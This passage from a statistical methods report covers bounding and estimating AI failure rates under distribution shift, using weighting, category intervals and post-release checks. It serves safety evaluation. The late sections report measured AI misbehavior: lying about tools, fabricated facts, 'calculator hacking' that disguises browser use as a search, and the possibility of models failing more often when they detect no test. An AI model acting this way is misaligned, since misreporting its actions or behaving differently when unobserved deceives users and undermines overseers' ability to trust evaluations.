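| All | 140% | 4,200 | 10,000 | 550 |

If the original 10,000 tests produced no failures, they would give a bound of 0.21% when agentic tasks reach 35% of use. Adding 550 agentic tests, also without failures, would lower the bound to 0.10%, as would a new failure-free set of only 4,200 tests. If the mix were known, 3,000 tests would be enough. Uncertainty about the mix requires 40% more because the categories' largest possible shares add up to 140%. An evaluator who knew nothing about the mix would set every category's largest share to 100% and need 3,000 tests of each.

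Covering rare categories requires few extra tests. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, 50 very infrequent classes get at least five tests each. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%.

The plan works only if the system passes every test, and a good system may still fail one. If a system fails on 0.02% of inputs of every kind, a fifth of the target, its chance of passing all 4,200 tests is 43%. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of 0.0025%, a fortieth of the target. An evaluator can allow for one failure by replacing 3.00 with 4.74, the expected number of failures at which the chance of seeing at most one is 5%. The plan then needs about 6,640 tests, and a system with the 0.02% failure rate has a 62% chance of failing at most one of them.

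The evaluator has to decide in advance how many failures to permit. The number of times a developer repeats the tests also matters. Suppose a system's failure rate is just above the limit, and after each failed attempt the developer makes a fix that changes nothing important and runs a fresh test set. Each attempt has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is up to 40%. A report of a failure-free test set should therefore state how many earlier versions failed.

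### Test sets skewed toward likely failures

When some failures are likely, the evaluator can learn more from the same number of tests by running more of the kinds of test that are more likely to fail. For example, the evaluator can draw prompts at random from a deployment log, giving prompts that look risky a higher probability. The evaluator sets these probabilities, so the weights are known. Prompts that a red team wrote by hand have no known probability of selection, so this method cannot weight them.

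The best probabilities are those that minimize the variance of a weighted result:

Σ P(x) · w(x)² · f(x) − R² = Σ Q(x)² · f(x)/P(x) − R²

R doesn't depend on the choice of P, so only the sum matters. Since the probabilities P(x) add up to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ Q(x)² · f(x)/P(x) ≥ ( Σ Q(x) · √f(x) )²

The two sides are equal when P(x) is proportional to Q(x) · √f(x). A kind of input that fails four times as often as another should therefore get twice as many tests relative to its share of deployment.

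If we take the example's measured failure rates as the true ones, the rule moves most of the tests out of everyday questions.

| Category | Inherited test set | Same mix as deployment | Minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,710 |
| Coding | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,410 |
| Health advice | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,280 |
| Long agentic tasks | 500 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.099 points | 0.061 points | 0.055 points |

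The evaluator would need 12,000 tests drawn from deployment, or 32,000 in the inherited proportions, to match the variance of the minimum-variance plan. Most of the reduction in tests comes from switching from the inherited mix to the deployment mix. Adjusting the mix further adds little because every category contributes a substantial share of the failures.

Skewing helps much more when a small, recognizable group of inputs causes most failures. Suppose 1% of deployment prompts ask the model to delete files, and the model fails on 30% of these and 0.01% of all others, so R is 0.31%. The best plan uses deletion requests for 36% of the tests and needs about a fourteenth as many tests as sampling from deployment.

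In practice, the evaluator has to guess the failure rates or estimate them from a pilot. If a category had no failures in the pilot, the rule would assign it no tests, so it is safer to use an upper bound on its failure rate.

If the evaluator expects no failures, the tests should have the same mix as deployment. M is then 1, which gives the lowest zero-failure bound, and any skew raises the bound. The evaluator therefore has to judge beforehand whether failures are likely.

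### Rare failures of language models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, skewed the choice of prompts toward likely failures. They turned GSM8K word problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each, and counted a version as a failure when most of several answers to it were wrong. They drew a batch of versions, raised the probability of drawing the names and numbers that occurred in the failures, and repeated this ten times.

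Failures were often highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where 81% of failures involved the number 35. There was essentially no saving on another template, where the same model failed on 2.59% of versions and the failures were spread out.

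Savings usually grew with the number of answers in the vote. The template that saved a factor of 156 with sixteen answers saved a factor of only about 1 with four. Voting removes one-off mistakes and leaves versions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The sampling rule that Kim and colleagues aim for, P proportional to Q · f, is optimal only when f equals √f, which means the model always gets a version right or always gets it wrong.

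Their confidence intervals use the normal approximation. They report savings only for settings where the intervals contained a reference value, computed from a billion resampled draws, in about 99% of 100 repetitions. An evaluator without such a reference can't make this check. For models with no failures in a million tests, they give the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate, 0.00053%. This bound needs no weights, because their procedure never moves away from the original distribution if it finds no failures.

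Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and change how responses are sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

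These are failure rates for single prompts, so the evaluator still has to average them over the deployment mix. Small changes in wording can greatly change a prompt's failure rate. In one case, a paraphrase raised the estimated rate of harmful answers by Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's weights instead of its activations. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the training of the altered model. The models were small and the events were artificial, such as the presence of particular tokens. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were only within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

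### When skewing backfires

Skewing makes the estimate worse if many failures come from the kinds of prompts that the evaluator tested rarely. In the file-deletion example, suppose the evaluator is confident that the model almost never fails on other prompts and puts 95% of 10,000 tests on deletion requests. In fact the model fails on 0.2% of the other prompts, so R is 0.50%. There is a 37% chance that the roughly 500 tests of other prompts contain no failure. In that case the estimate is about 0.30%, and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.31%.

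The margin is narrow because it reflects only the many failures on deletion requests. Splitting the permitted error equally between the two kinds of prompt would give a valid bound of about 1.0%, nearly three-quarters of which would come from the 500 prompts with no failures.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same problem in real models. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then sampled from altered versions with that training partly or wholly reversed. They compared two reweighted estimates with direct counts for 12 failure rates on function-writing tasks. In seven cases, the skewed sample included at least 90% of the failures seen in direct sampling, where a failure counted as included if the same program appeared in the skewed sample. In those seven cases, the reweighted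 estimates were between 0.70 and 1.55 times the direct rate.

In one case, the skewed sample contained none of the programs behind the 21 directly observed failures. Both reweighted estimates were less than 2% of the direct rate, and both 95% intervals stayed below 3% of it. In another case without any shared programs, one estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure had a very large weight, although the direct rate came from only five failures. The evaluator can't detect this kind of gap from the skewed sample, only from the direct sampling that the method is meant to avoid.

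Reichherzer and colleagues prefer to extrapolate from the altered model to the original, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. For 37 of the 41 rates they studied, the extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count. The method does not need the skewed sample to contain the same failures, but it has no guarantee if the change is not linear. One extrapolation was five times too high.

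A simpler protection is to mix the original distribution into the skewed one, as both Kim and colleagues and Angell and colleagues do. If a share λ of the tests comes from deployment, P(x) is at least λ · Q(x), so no weight exceeds 1/λ. With λ = ½ in the file deletion example, the evaluator would run about 4,950 tests of other prompts and expect ten failures if those prompts fail at a rate of 0.2%. If the original guess of 0.01% had been right, the mixed plan would need about a twelfth as many tests as sampling from deployment, compared with a fourteenth for the best plan.

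The half of the tests drawn from deployment is also an ordinary unweighted sample, so the evaluator can compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from that half alone as a check. Those 5,000 tests are likely to reveal a missed kind of failure only if it affects more than about 0.06% of deployment inputs.

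## Adding the error in the weights to the bound

The bounds in the last two sections treat the weights as exact, but an evaluator estimates them from a limited sample of deployment requests. Estimated weights ŵ imply a deployment distribution of their own, which gives input x the probability

Q̂(x) = P(x) · ŵ(x) / Σ P(x′) · ŵ(x′)

The self-normalized estimate approaches R′, the failure rate under Q̂, and a 95% bound computed with these weights bounds R′. Grading more tests reduces the uncertainty about R′ but doesn't change the gap between R′ and R.

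### How far off the failure rate can be

The gap is a sum over all inputs that the system can receive:

R − R′ = Σ [Q(x) − Q̂(x)] · f(x)

Since f(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the system fails on every input that Q̂ makes too rare and on no others. Hence

R − R′ ≤ Σ [Q(x) − Q̂(x)] over inputs where Q(x) > Q̂(x) = TV(Q, Q̂)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If the estimated weights average one, TV equals half the average of |w − ŵ| over the test distribution. The plain estimate also depends on the absolute size of the weights, and Aldirawi and colleagues show that its error is at most the average of |w − ŵ|.

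Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the distance for a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after the arm moves. They made large movements more common in deployment than in the calibration data and trained a classifier to estimate the weights. The distance between the distribution implied by the learned weights and the true one was 0.7–0.9%. This was an easy case, because the classifier used a single feature and its form matched the true ratio exactly. They could also calculate the distance instead of estimating it, because the experiment drew on only 192 recorded movements.

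An error of this size hardly mattered for their purpose of building prediction sets that contain the true outcome 90% of the time. At the strongest shift, the sets contained it 55.0% of the time without weights, 90.9% with learned weights and 91.0% with exact weights. But in the four-category example, a distance of 0.9% could more than triple the failure rate, from 0.37% to about 1.27%. Adding this 0.9% to the rejection-sampling bound of 0.63% gives 1.53%.

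### Why the actual error is often smaller

The worst case occurs only if the model fails on nearly all the requests whose probability the weights understate. Suppose 0.9% of deployment requests contain a jailbreak that always works, and the estimated weights give such requests almost no probability. The estimated failure rate would be about 0.37% and the true rate about 1.27%. An error of the same size in the balance between everyday questions and coding would change the estimate by less than 0.001 percentage points, because the model handles nearly all requests of both kinds correctly.

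The differences Q(x) − Q̂(x) add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from f(x) does not change the gap. If f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest failure probabilities, then

R − R′ ≤ TV(Q, Q̂) · (f_max − f_min)

With category as the only feature, the failure rates in the example range from 0.1% to 1.0%. A distance of 0.9% therefore changes R by at most 0.008 percentage points, which is the distance multiplied by the width of that range. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) uses the same product and constructs a case in which the error equals it. The product is less helpful when the inputs are individual prompts, because some prompts probably always fail and others never do.

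The category shares estimated from a sample of 5,000 deployment requests typically differ from the true shares by about one percentage point in total variation. The resulting standard error in the failure rate, calculated earlier, is about 200 times smaller.

When failures are rare, a bound on the relative error in the weights is more useful than total variation because it gives a limit that shrinks with the failure rate. If the estimated weights average one and every input's true weight is at most 10% above its estimate, R is at most 1.1 times R′.

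### Errors that the data do not reveal

We can't compute the distance in practice because we don't know the true weights. Mittal and Gupta derive a limit on the weight error from the classifier's regret, the amount by which its average log loss (a standard penalty for wrong probabilities) exceeds that of the best possible classifier. In their experiment, this limit allowed for a loss of 18 to 24 points of coverage, although the true distance was below one point. The limit also requires an upper bound on the regret, but the loss of the best possible classifier is unknown in a real deployment.

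The effective sample size doesn't reveal the error either. Lou and Luo skewed a set of clothing images toward those that were hard for a classifier, and chose prediction sets intended to have an error rate above 10% in at most 5% of repetitions. With the true weights, the error rate exceeded 10% in 7.0% of repetitions. With estimated weights, it did so in 6.5% when the inputs to the weight classifier were the image classifier's class probabilities and summaries of its uncertainty, and in 28.0% when the inputs were only the probabilities. In the last case the weights were too close to equal, so the effective sample size remained at about 80% of the sample and none of the overlap checks detected a problem.

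A valid bound must therefore hold for every set of weights consistent with the data and some stated assumption. Three approaches do this or partly avoid the need for it.

### Intervals for the category shares

With a few categories, the evaluator can bound the failure rates and the deployment shares separately, then look for the worst combination:

1. Divide the permitted error probability between the failure rates and the shares.
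2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each category's failure rate from the graded tests.
3. Compute an upper bound on each category's share of deployment from the unlabeled requests.
4. Give the category with the highest failure-rate bound the largest share it can have, then the next highest, until the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose the four categories appear in the 5,000 unlabeled requests in the same proportions as in the example. The evaluator allots 4 percentage points of error probability to the failure rates and 1 to the shares, and divides each evenly among the four categories. Each failure-rate bound then has 99% confidence and each share bound 99.75%.

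| Category | Requests in the log | Largest share | Share in the worst mix | Bound on failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1,500 | 31.9% | 24.9% | 0.26% | 0.07 points |
| Coding | 1,500 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.48% | 0.15 points |
| Health advice | 1,000 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0.97% | 0.21 points |
| Long agentic tasks | 1,000 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 2.60% | 0.56 points |
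| All | 5,000 | | 100% | | 0.99 points |

The bound is 0.99%, compared with 0.91% when the shares were known. About 0.03 percentage points of the increase come from the smaller error probability left for the failure rates, and 0.05 from the less favorable mix. With 50,000 unlabeled requests, the bound would be 0.95%.

#### Dividing the permitted error

As with the uncovered share, any division of the 5% is valid if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the grades.

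| For the failure rates | For the shares | Bound on R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 points | 1.13% |
| 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.04% |
| 4 points | 1 point | 0.99% |
| 4.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.98% |

Most of the error probability should again go to the failure rates, because failures are scarce. Reducing the part for the shares from 1 percentage point to 0.1 has almost no effect, since an interval widens slowly as the confidence level rises. If some requests are of untested kinds, the bound on their share also needs a small part of the 5%.

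The share intervals again assume independent requests. If the log came from 50 customers, each sending one kind of request, agentic tasks could make up about 40% of deployment, and the bound would be about 1.5%.

The method needs no weights for individual prompts, but it still requires that tests and deployment requests in the same category fail equally often.

### Intervals around each weight

Park and colleagues extend rejection sampling to weights known only to within an interval. They weight each failed test by the upper limit of its interval and each passed test by the lower limit, set M to the largest upper limit, and then proceed as if these weights were exact.

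One more surviving failure can only raise the Clopper–Pearson bound, and one more surviving pass can only lower it. For a given set of random numbers, this choice of weights therefore gives the highest bound possible with weights inside the intervals. If the intervals contain all the true weights with probability 1 − δ_w, and the Clopper–Pearson bound has error probability δ_C, the resulting bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ_C. Park and colleagues split the permitted error equally between δ_w and δ_C.

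To find the intervals, they sort inputs into bins and count how many test inputs and deployment inputs fall into each. Clopper–Pearson intervals for the two shares then give limits on the weight:

lower limit = (lowest deployment share − E) / (highest test share + E)

upper limit = (highest deployment share + E) / (lowest test share − E)

E allows for variation in probability within a bin. A negative numerator in the first formula counts as zero. The approach builds on *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008), which analyzes how errors in weights from such counts affect a model trained on the weighted data.

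In the example, the categories can serve as bins. Setting E = 0 and allotting 1 percentage point of error probability to all the intervals together gives these results.

| Category | True weight | Interval | Chance that a pass survives | Chance that a failure survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.6 | 0.54–0.66 | 11% | 13% |
| Coding | 1 | 0.89–1.13 | 18% | 22% |
| Health advice | 1.33 | 1.13–1.58 | 22% | 31% |
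| Long agentic tasks | 4 | 3.17–5.05 | 63% | 100% |

About 1,700 tests remain, including 9 failures. The bound is 0.94% at 96% confidence, compared with 0.63% at 95% confidence when the weights are known. The largest weight is 5.05 instead of 4, and the procedure discards more than a third of the passed agentic tests while keeping all the failed ones.

This is more pessimistic than necessary. Two agentic tests in the same bin have the same weight by assumption, so a failed one cannot have a weight of 5.05 while a passed one has 3.17. If the evaluator finds the worst case using a single weight for each bin, the bound falls to about 0.8%. Park and colleagues also note that the true weights must average one. Adding this constraint would narrow the possibilities further, but it makes the exact worst case hard to find.

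#### The assumption behind the intervals

The intervals are valid if both distributions are constant to within E in each bin. This holds for small enough bins when the densities change smoothly, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of features. Splitting each of 20 features in half gives more than a million bins, far more than 10,000 tests can fill.

Park and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of input and sorted inputs into ten bins by the classifier's estimate of the weight. This heuristic doesn't guarantee that the true weight is constant within a bin. They set E to 0.001 without a systematic way to choose it, although E = 0 also kept errors below the limit in their experiments.

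In the example, agentic tasks would be a misleading bin if long ones made up a larger share of them in deployment than in the tests. The weights we found earlier, 2 for short tasks and 12 for long ones, both lie outside the interval from 3.17 to 5.05. More unlabeled requests would narrow the interval around 4, the average for the category.

#### Results on image data

They tested the method on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, where an error means that the set omits the true label. The limit on the error rate was 10%, and the permitted probability of exceeding it was 1 in 100,000. In the test on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, the calibration data included all the styles and the deployment data included only one.

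Without weights, the average error was 14.2% on sketches and 36.3% on infographics. When the method used the best single estimate of each bin's weight, the error was 10.5% on sketches, 10.3% on paintings and 10.7% on infographics. The estimated weights were only slightly wrong, but that was enough to push the error over the limit. When the method used intervals for the weights instead, the error was between 6.0% and 7.8% for all six styles.

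The other experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the calibration data. The deployment images were similar photographs with synthetic corruptions, or with small changes designed to fool a classifier. The original and altered images need not overlap at all, so Park and colleagues first trained the network to represent both in a similar way. With intervals around the weights, the error rates for the two kinds of change were 6.1% and 4.9%. Raw weights from the classifier gave sets that contained all 1,000 labels, which always include the right label but are useless.

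Using the intervals made the sets larger, averaging 40 labels for sketches instead of 26. The experiments are good evidence that the heuristic bins can work for error limits near 10%, with 20,000 to 50,000 graded images. They provide little evidence about failure rates below 1%, where a group of inputs too small to affect a 10% error rate could cause most of the failures.

### Adding a model of the failures

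A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a second model, f̂(x), which predicts the probability of failure from the features of the input. Morrison and colleagues developed one for the lung-cancer problem described earlier. With n tests xᵢ and m unlabeled deployment requests x′ⱼ, it is

(1/m) Σⱼ f̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) · [yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)]

The first term averages the predicted failure probability over deployment requests. The second corrects the prediction using the graded tests, weighting the prediction error on each test by how common its kind of input is in deployment.

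#### Why one correct model is enough

For large samples and fixed models, the estimate approaches Σ Q(x) · f̂(x) + Σ P(x) · ŵ(x) · [f(x) − f̂(x)]. Subtract R = Σ Q(x) · f(x) and replace Q(x) by P(x) · w(x). The remaining error is

Σ P(x) · [ŵ(x) − w(x)] · [f(x) − f̂(x)]

Each term is the error in the weight multiplied by the error in the predicted failure probability. If either model is exactly right, every term is zero.

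When the weights and the failure model are both somewhat wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the estimated weight of agentic tasks is 3 instead of 4, the failure model predicts a failure rate of 0.8% for them instead of 1.0%, and everything else is right. The plain weighted estimate would be 0.05 percentage points too low, and averaging the model's predictions over deployment would give an estimate 0.04 points too low. The doubly robust estimate would be only 0.01 points too low.

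This property makes flexible machine-learning models more usable. Their errors often shrink more slowly than 1/√n, which is too slow for the usual confidence interval around a weighted estimate to be valid. With 10,000 tests, errors that shrink like n^(−1/4) are about a tenth, while 1/√n is a hundredth. The product of two such errors is also about a hundredth, and if the product shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n, the usual interval becomes valid as the sample grows. When the models are very flexible, Morrison and colleagues recommend splitting the sample so that the evaluator never applies a model to an observation used to fit it.

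Double robustness adds nothing if the weights and the failure model both use only the four categories. When f̂ is the measured failure rate in each category, the errors yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) sum to zero within each category, so the second term is zero and the estimate is again 0.37%. Double robustness can help when the two models use different information, for example if the weights come from a classifier on embeddings and the failure model uses task length.

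#### Large samples and rare failures

The guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows. Morrison and colleagues show that the estimate is then normally distributed around the true rate, and they calculate its spread from a variance formula or by the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the data. Neither method guarantees an error probability for a particular number of tests.

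We saw that the normal approximation, which gives 0.53% in the example, is too low about twice as often as it should be. The bootstrap doesn't help when the test set has no failures, because the resamples have none either. Any reasonable failure model also predicts a rate close to zero, so the upper bound is close to zero instead of 0.12%.

A failure model is also hard to fit to 22 failures. If it predicts zero everywhere, the formula reduces to the plain weighted estimate, which depends entirely on the weights. If the weight model and the failure model both miss the same rare kind of request, the product of their errors can be large, and the confidence interval does not account for it. A doubly robust estimate is therefore a good check on the central estimate, but it should not replace a bound with a finite-sample guarantee.

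### Charging for departures from covariate shift

The methods above all require f(x) to be the same in testing and deployment. Lou and Luo remove that requirement by adding a term for any change. They study systems with an adjustable threshold, which the evaluator sets so that the weighted failure rate on the graded data is at most a chosen target. With a stated probability, the true failure rate is then at most the sum of four terms:

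- the target
- the weight error multiplied by the variation in failure probability across inputs
- an allowance for changes in the failure probability between testing and deployment
- a margin for the limited number of graded tests.

The second term is the product derived above. The third is zero under covariate shift. Lou and Luo point out that ungraded deployment data can't be used to estimate it, however much there is, so an evaluator has to choose a value for it or grade some real requests.

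They also tested their method on a real shift between countries, using a model that estimates household wealth from satellite images. Across 747 random splits of the data from nine countries that the model had not seen, their method's error exceeded the 10% target in 1.6% of splits, compared with 26% and 29% for two methods that ignored the shift. The splits had passed a check for overlap, so the result does not apply to countries unlike any in the calibration data.

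The bound is too loose for rare failures. Its last term has the same form as Hoeffding's margin, which is 4.9 percentage points in the example. A refined version uses the effective sample size instead of the largest weight, but 1/√6,470 is still 1.2 percentage points.

The evaluator can add the third term to a tighter bound. If no input's failure probability rises by more than g between testing and deployment, R rises by at most g. For rare failures, it is easier to justify a limit on the factor by which the probability rises than a fixed limit like g. If the model might fail up to twice as often when nothing indicates a test, the category bound of 0.99% becomes 1.98%. The evaluator has to get this factor from evidence outside the test set, such as the experiments on evaluation awareness described earlier.

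### Assumptions about the weights

None of these methods gives an informative guarantee for high-dimensional inputs without an assumption about the weights. Suppose a category contains so many possible prompts that none ever occurs twice in the evaluator's samples. Deployment might use all of them equally, as the tests do, or only one-tenth of them, scattered at random among the rest, with a weight of 10 each. The evaluator cannot tell these cases apart, because every prompt in the log is new in both. In the second case, if all the failures are in that tenth, the true failure rate is ten times the measured one, even though the overlap condition holds and no weight exceeds 10.

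With an even smaller fraction, the true rate could reach 100%, so a bound that is valid in every such case is useless. Lou and Luo cite a proof by Qiu and colleagues that, similarly, prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee under an unknown covariate shift cannot be informative. Each method must exclude such cases by assumption.

| Method | Assumption about the weights | Bound for the example |
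|---|---|---|
| Total variation added to the bound | Their total error is below a stated limit | 1.53% for a limit of 0.9% |
| Category intervals | Differences within a category do not affect the failure rate | 0.99% |
| Robust rejection sampling | They are nearly constant within each bin | 0.94% |
| Doubly robust estimate | They or the failure model become accurate as the sample grows | 0.53%, not guaranteed |
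| Lou and Luo's bound | Their error is known and they come from separate data | Above 1% |

For a test set with about 20 failures, category intervals are the most practical of these. The evaluator can state the assumption in one sentence and test it by splitting a category and comparing the parts. A bound based on classifier scores may be slightly lower, but its assumption is much harder to judge because it concerns groups of prompts that may have only a score in common.

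## Checking the estimate against measured deployment rates

Each bound in the last section assumes something about the weights that we cannot confirm from test results and ungraded requests. Graded results from the deployment distribution can show whether the estimate was right. Researchers have made this check on labeled data sets by estimating a model's accuracy on a second data set without using its labels, then using the labels to measure the actual accuracy. OpenAI has compared estimates with measured rates on real traffic.

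### Estimates compared with known accuracy

Chen and colleagues fit their slice weights to the answers to yes-or-no questions about each input. They compared these weights with weights from a classifier and with no weighting. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Difference between the two data sets | No weights | Classifier weights | Slice weights |
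|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments mention identity groups in different proportions | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs come from many genres instead of one, three possible answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same sentence pairs, two possible answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues created the differences in the first two rows by resampling along the same features that the slices describe. The good results in those rows confirm the arithmetic of reweighting but are little evidence of how well it works when the features must be chosen. In the last two rows they didn't control the difference, and the errors were larger. When there were two possible answers, all three standard weighting methods did worse than using no weights. When there were three, the estimate using the classifier's weights was off by 17.9 points for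 one model's accuracy, while the largest error without weights was 15.6 points.

They also tried a harder set of sentence pairs, in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. They moved 1% of these pairs into the test set so that the two sets overlapped. A single slice for shared words gave an average error of 16.9 points. As they added slices, the error fell to 11.8, 6.9 and 5.9 points, and to 0.6 when they included a classifier's output as a slice. An evaluator without labels could not have told which of the five estimates was closest.

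An error of 0.12 or 0.16 percentage points is small for an accuracy near 95%, but it would be about 32% or 43% of the 0.37% failure rate in the four-category example.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, ran a much larger comparison on US census data. They trained models on 2015 records for tasks such as predicting income, used labeled 2016 records as the test set, and estimated performance on groups of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of model and data set, with 36,557 groups of records. They divided the error of each estimate by the standard error of the measured performance on 2,000 records, which is about 0.9 percentage points for an accuracy of 80%.

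| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set figure without correction | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Change in the model's average confidence | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE, the method they propose | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even a perfect estimate would have an average error of about 0.8 standard errors, because performance measured on 2,000 records varies by chance. For accuracy, importance weighting reduced the average error above that minimum from 0.82 to 0.24 standard errors. The correction was worthwhile only when performance had really changed, because the uncorrected test-set figure was accurate enough for changes of less than two standard errors.

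PAPE uses the weighted tests to learn how often the model is right at each confidence score, then averages those probabilities over the deployment records. A probability varies less than a result of 0 or 1, so this estimate is steadier than one from ordinary importance weighting. But PAPE needs a score that predicts failure, and a language model that gives bad health advice usually gives no such score. Białek and colleagues also say their method works best on low-dimensional data, and free text has far more features than census records.

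### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior

In more recent work on language models in use, Williams and colleagues replayed earlier conversations through a new model and used the share of bad replies, without reweighting, as a forecast. In the terms used here, P is the old traffic, Q is the new traffic, and every weight is one. The errors in this uncorrected forecast therefore reflect both the change in traffic and any other differences between the replay and real use.

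The comparison covered 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as inventing the results of a tool. A GPT-5 model graded each final reply with a fixed prompt. The main forecast for GPT-5.4 was based on conversations with GPT-5.2 and was compared with about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

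The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, then improved the replay after GPT-5.4's release and registered new ones on 20 April. It did not look at the production results until the next day, so it made the forecasts in the main analysis without knowing the outcomes, although it finished them after the model's release.

#### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across forecasts for three models. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

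| Behavior | Forecast | Measured in use | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as frequent as forecast. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, it corresponds to roughly three cases. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound for three cases in 200,000 is 3.9 per 100,000, and the measured rate was nine times that bound.

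Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and seven were too high. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 1.5, while all five errors greater than a factor of two were underestimates. This is a problem for anyone who wants an upper bound, though another model might show a different pattern.

The forecasts correctly predicted whether a behavior's rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. For the disallowed-content categories alone, they were right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

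The replay did less well against a baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only three of the nine that changed less. An earlier analysis was more favorable to the replay (p = 0.20), partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found and corrected this error after seeing the outcomes.

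#### Traffic shift and replay mismatch

Replaying GPT-5.4's own production conversations through GPT-5.4, as described earlier, splits the forecast error into two factors:

forecast / measured rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / measured rate)

The first factor comes from the change in traffic and the second from differences between the replay and production. The two can cancel. If the traffic shift makes a forecast 1.5 times too low and the replay makes it 1.5 times too high, the forecast matches the measured rate exactly.

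Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the second factor. Reweighting the inputs can't correct these errors, because f(x) has changed. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been the factor of about 2.5 given earlier. An uncorrected traffic error of that size would make the true rate in the four-category example 0.93% instead of 0.37%.

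Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause of the mismatch was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used in production, and they say they have since fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which used replay to estimate rates before release, still warned of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI reports that replayed and measured rates for GPT-5.4 agreed roughly within their error bars for internal coding agents, where a second model simulated the tools.

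#### Public conversations in place of private ones

An outside evaluator could use the same method with a public log. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not reweight the WildChat conversations, so it doesn't show how much reweighting could narrow the gap with production data.

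Outside evaluators also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the mean error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A check after release

Once people are using the system, the evaluator can test the reported bound directly:

1. Before release, write down the bound, the definition of a failure, the grading method and the dates of the check.
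2. After release, draw a random sample of requests from all the traffic that the bound covers.
3. Grade the responses and count the failures.
4. Work out how many failures would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were equal to the bound. A count that high or higher contradicts the bound.

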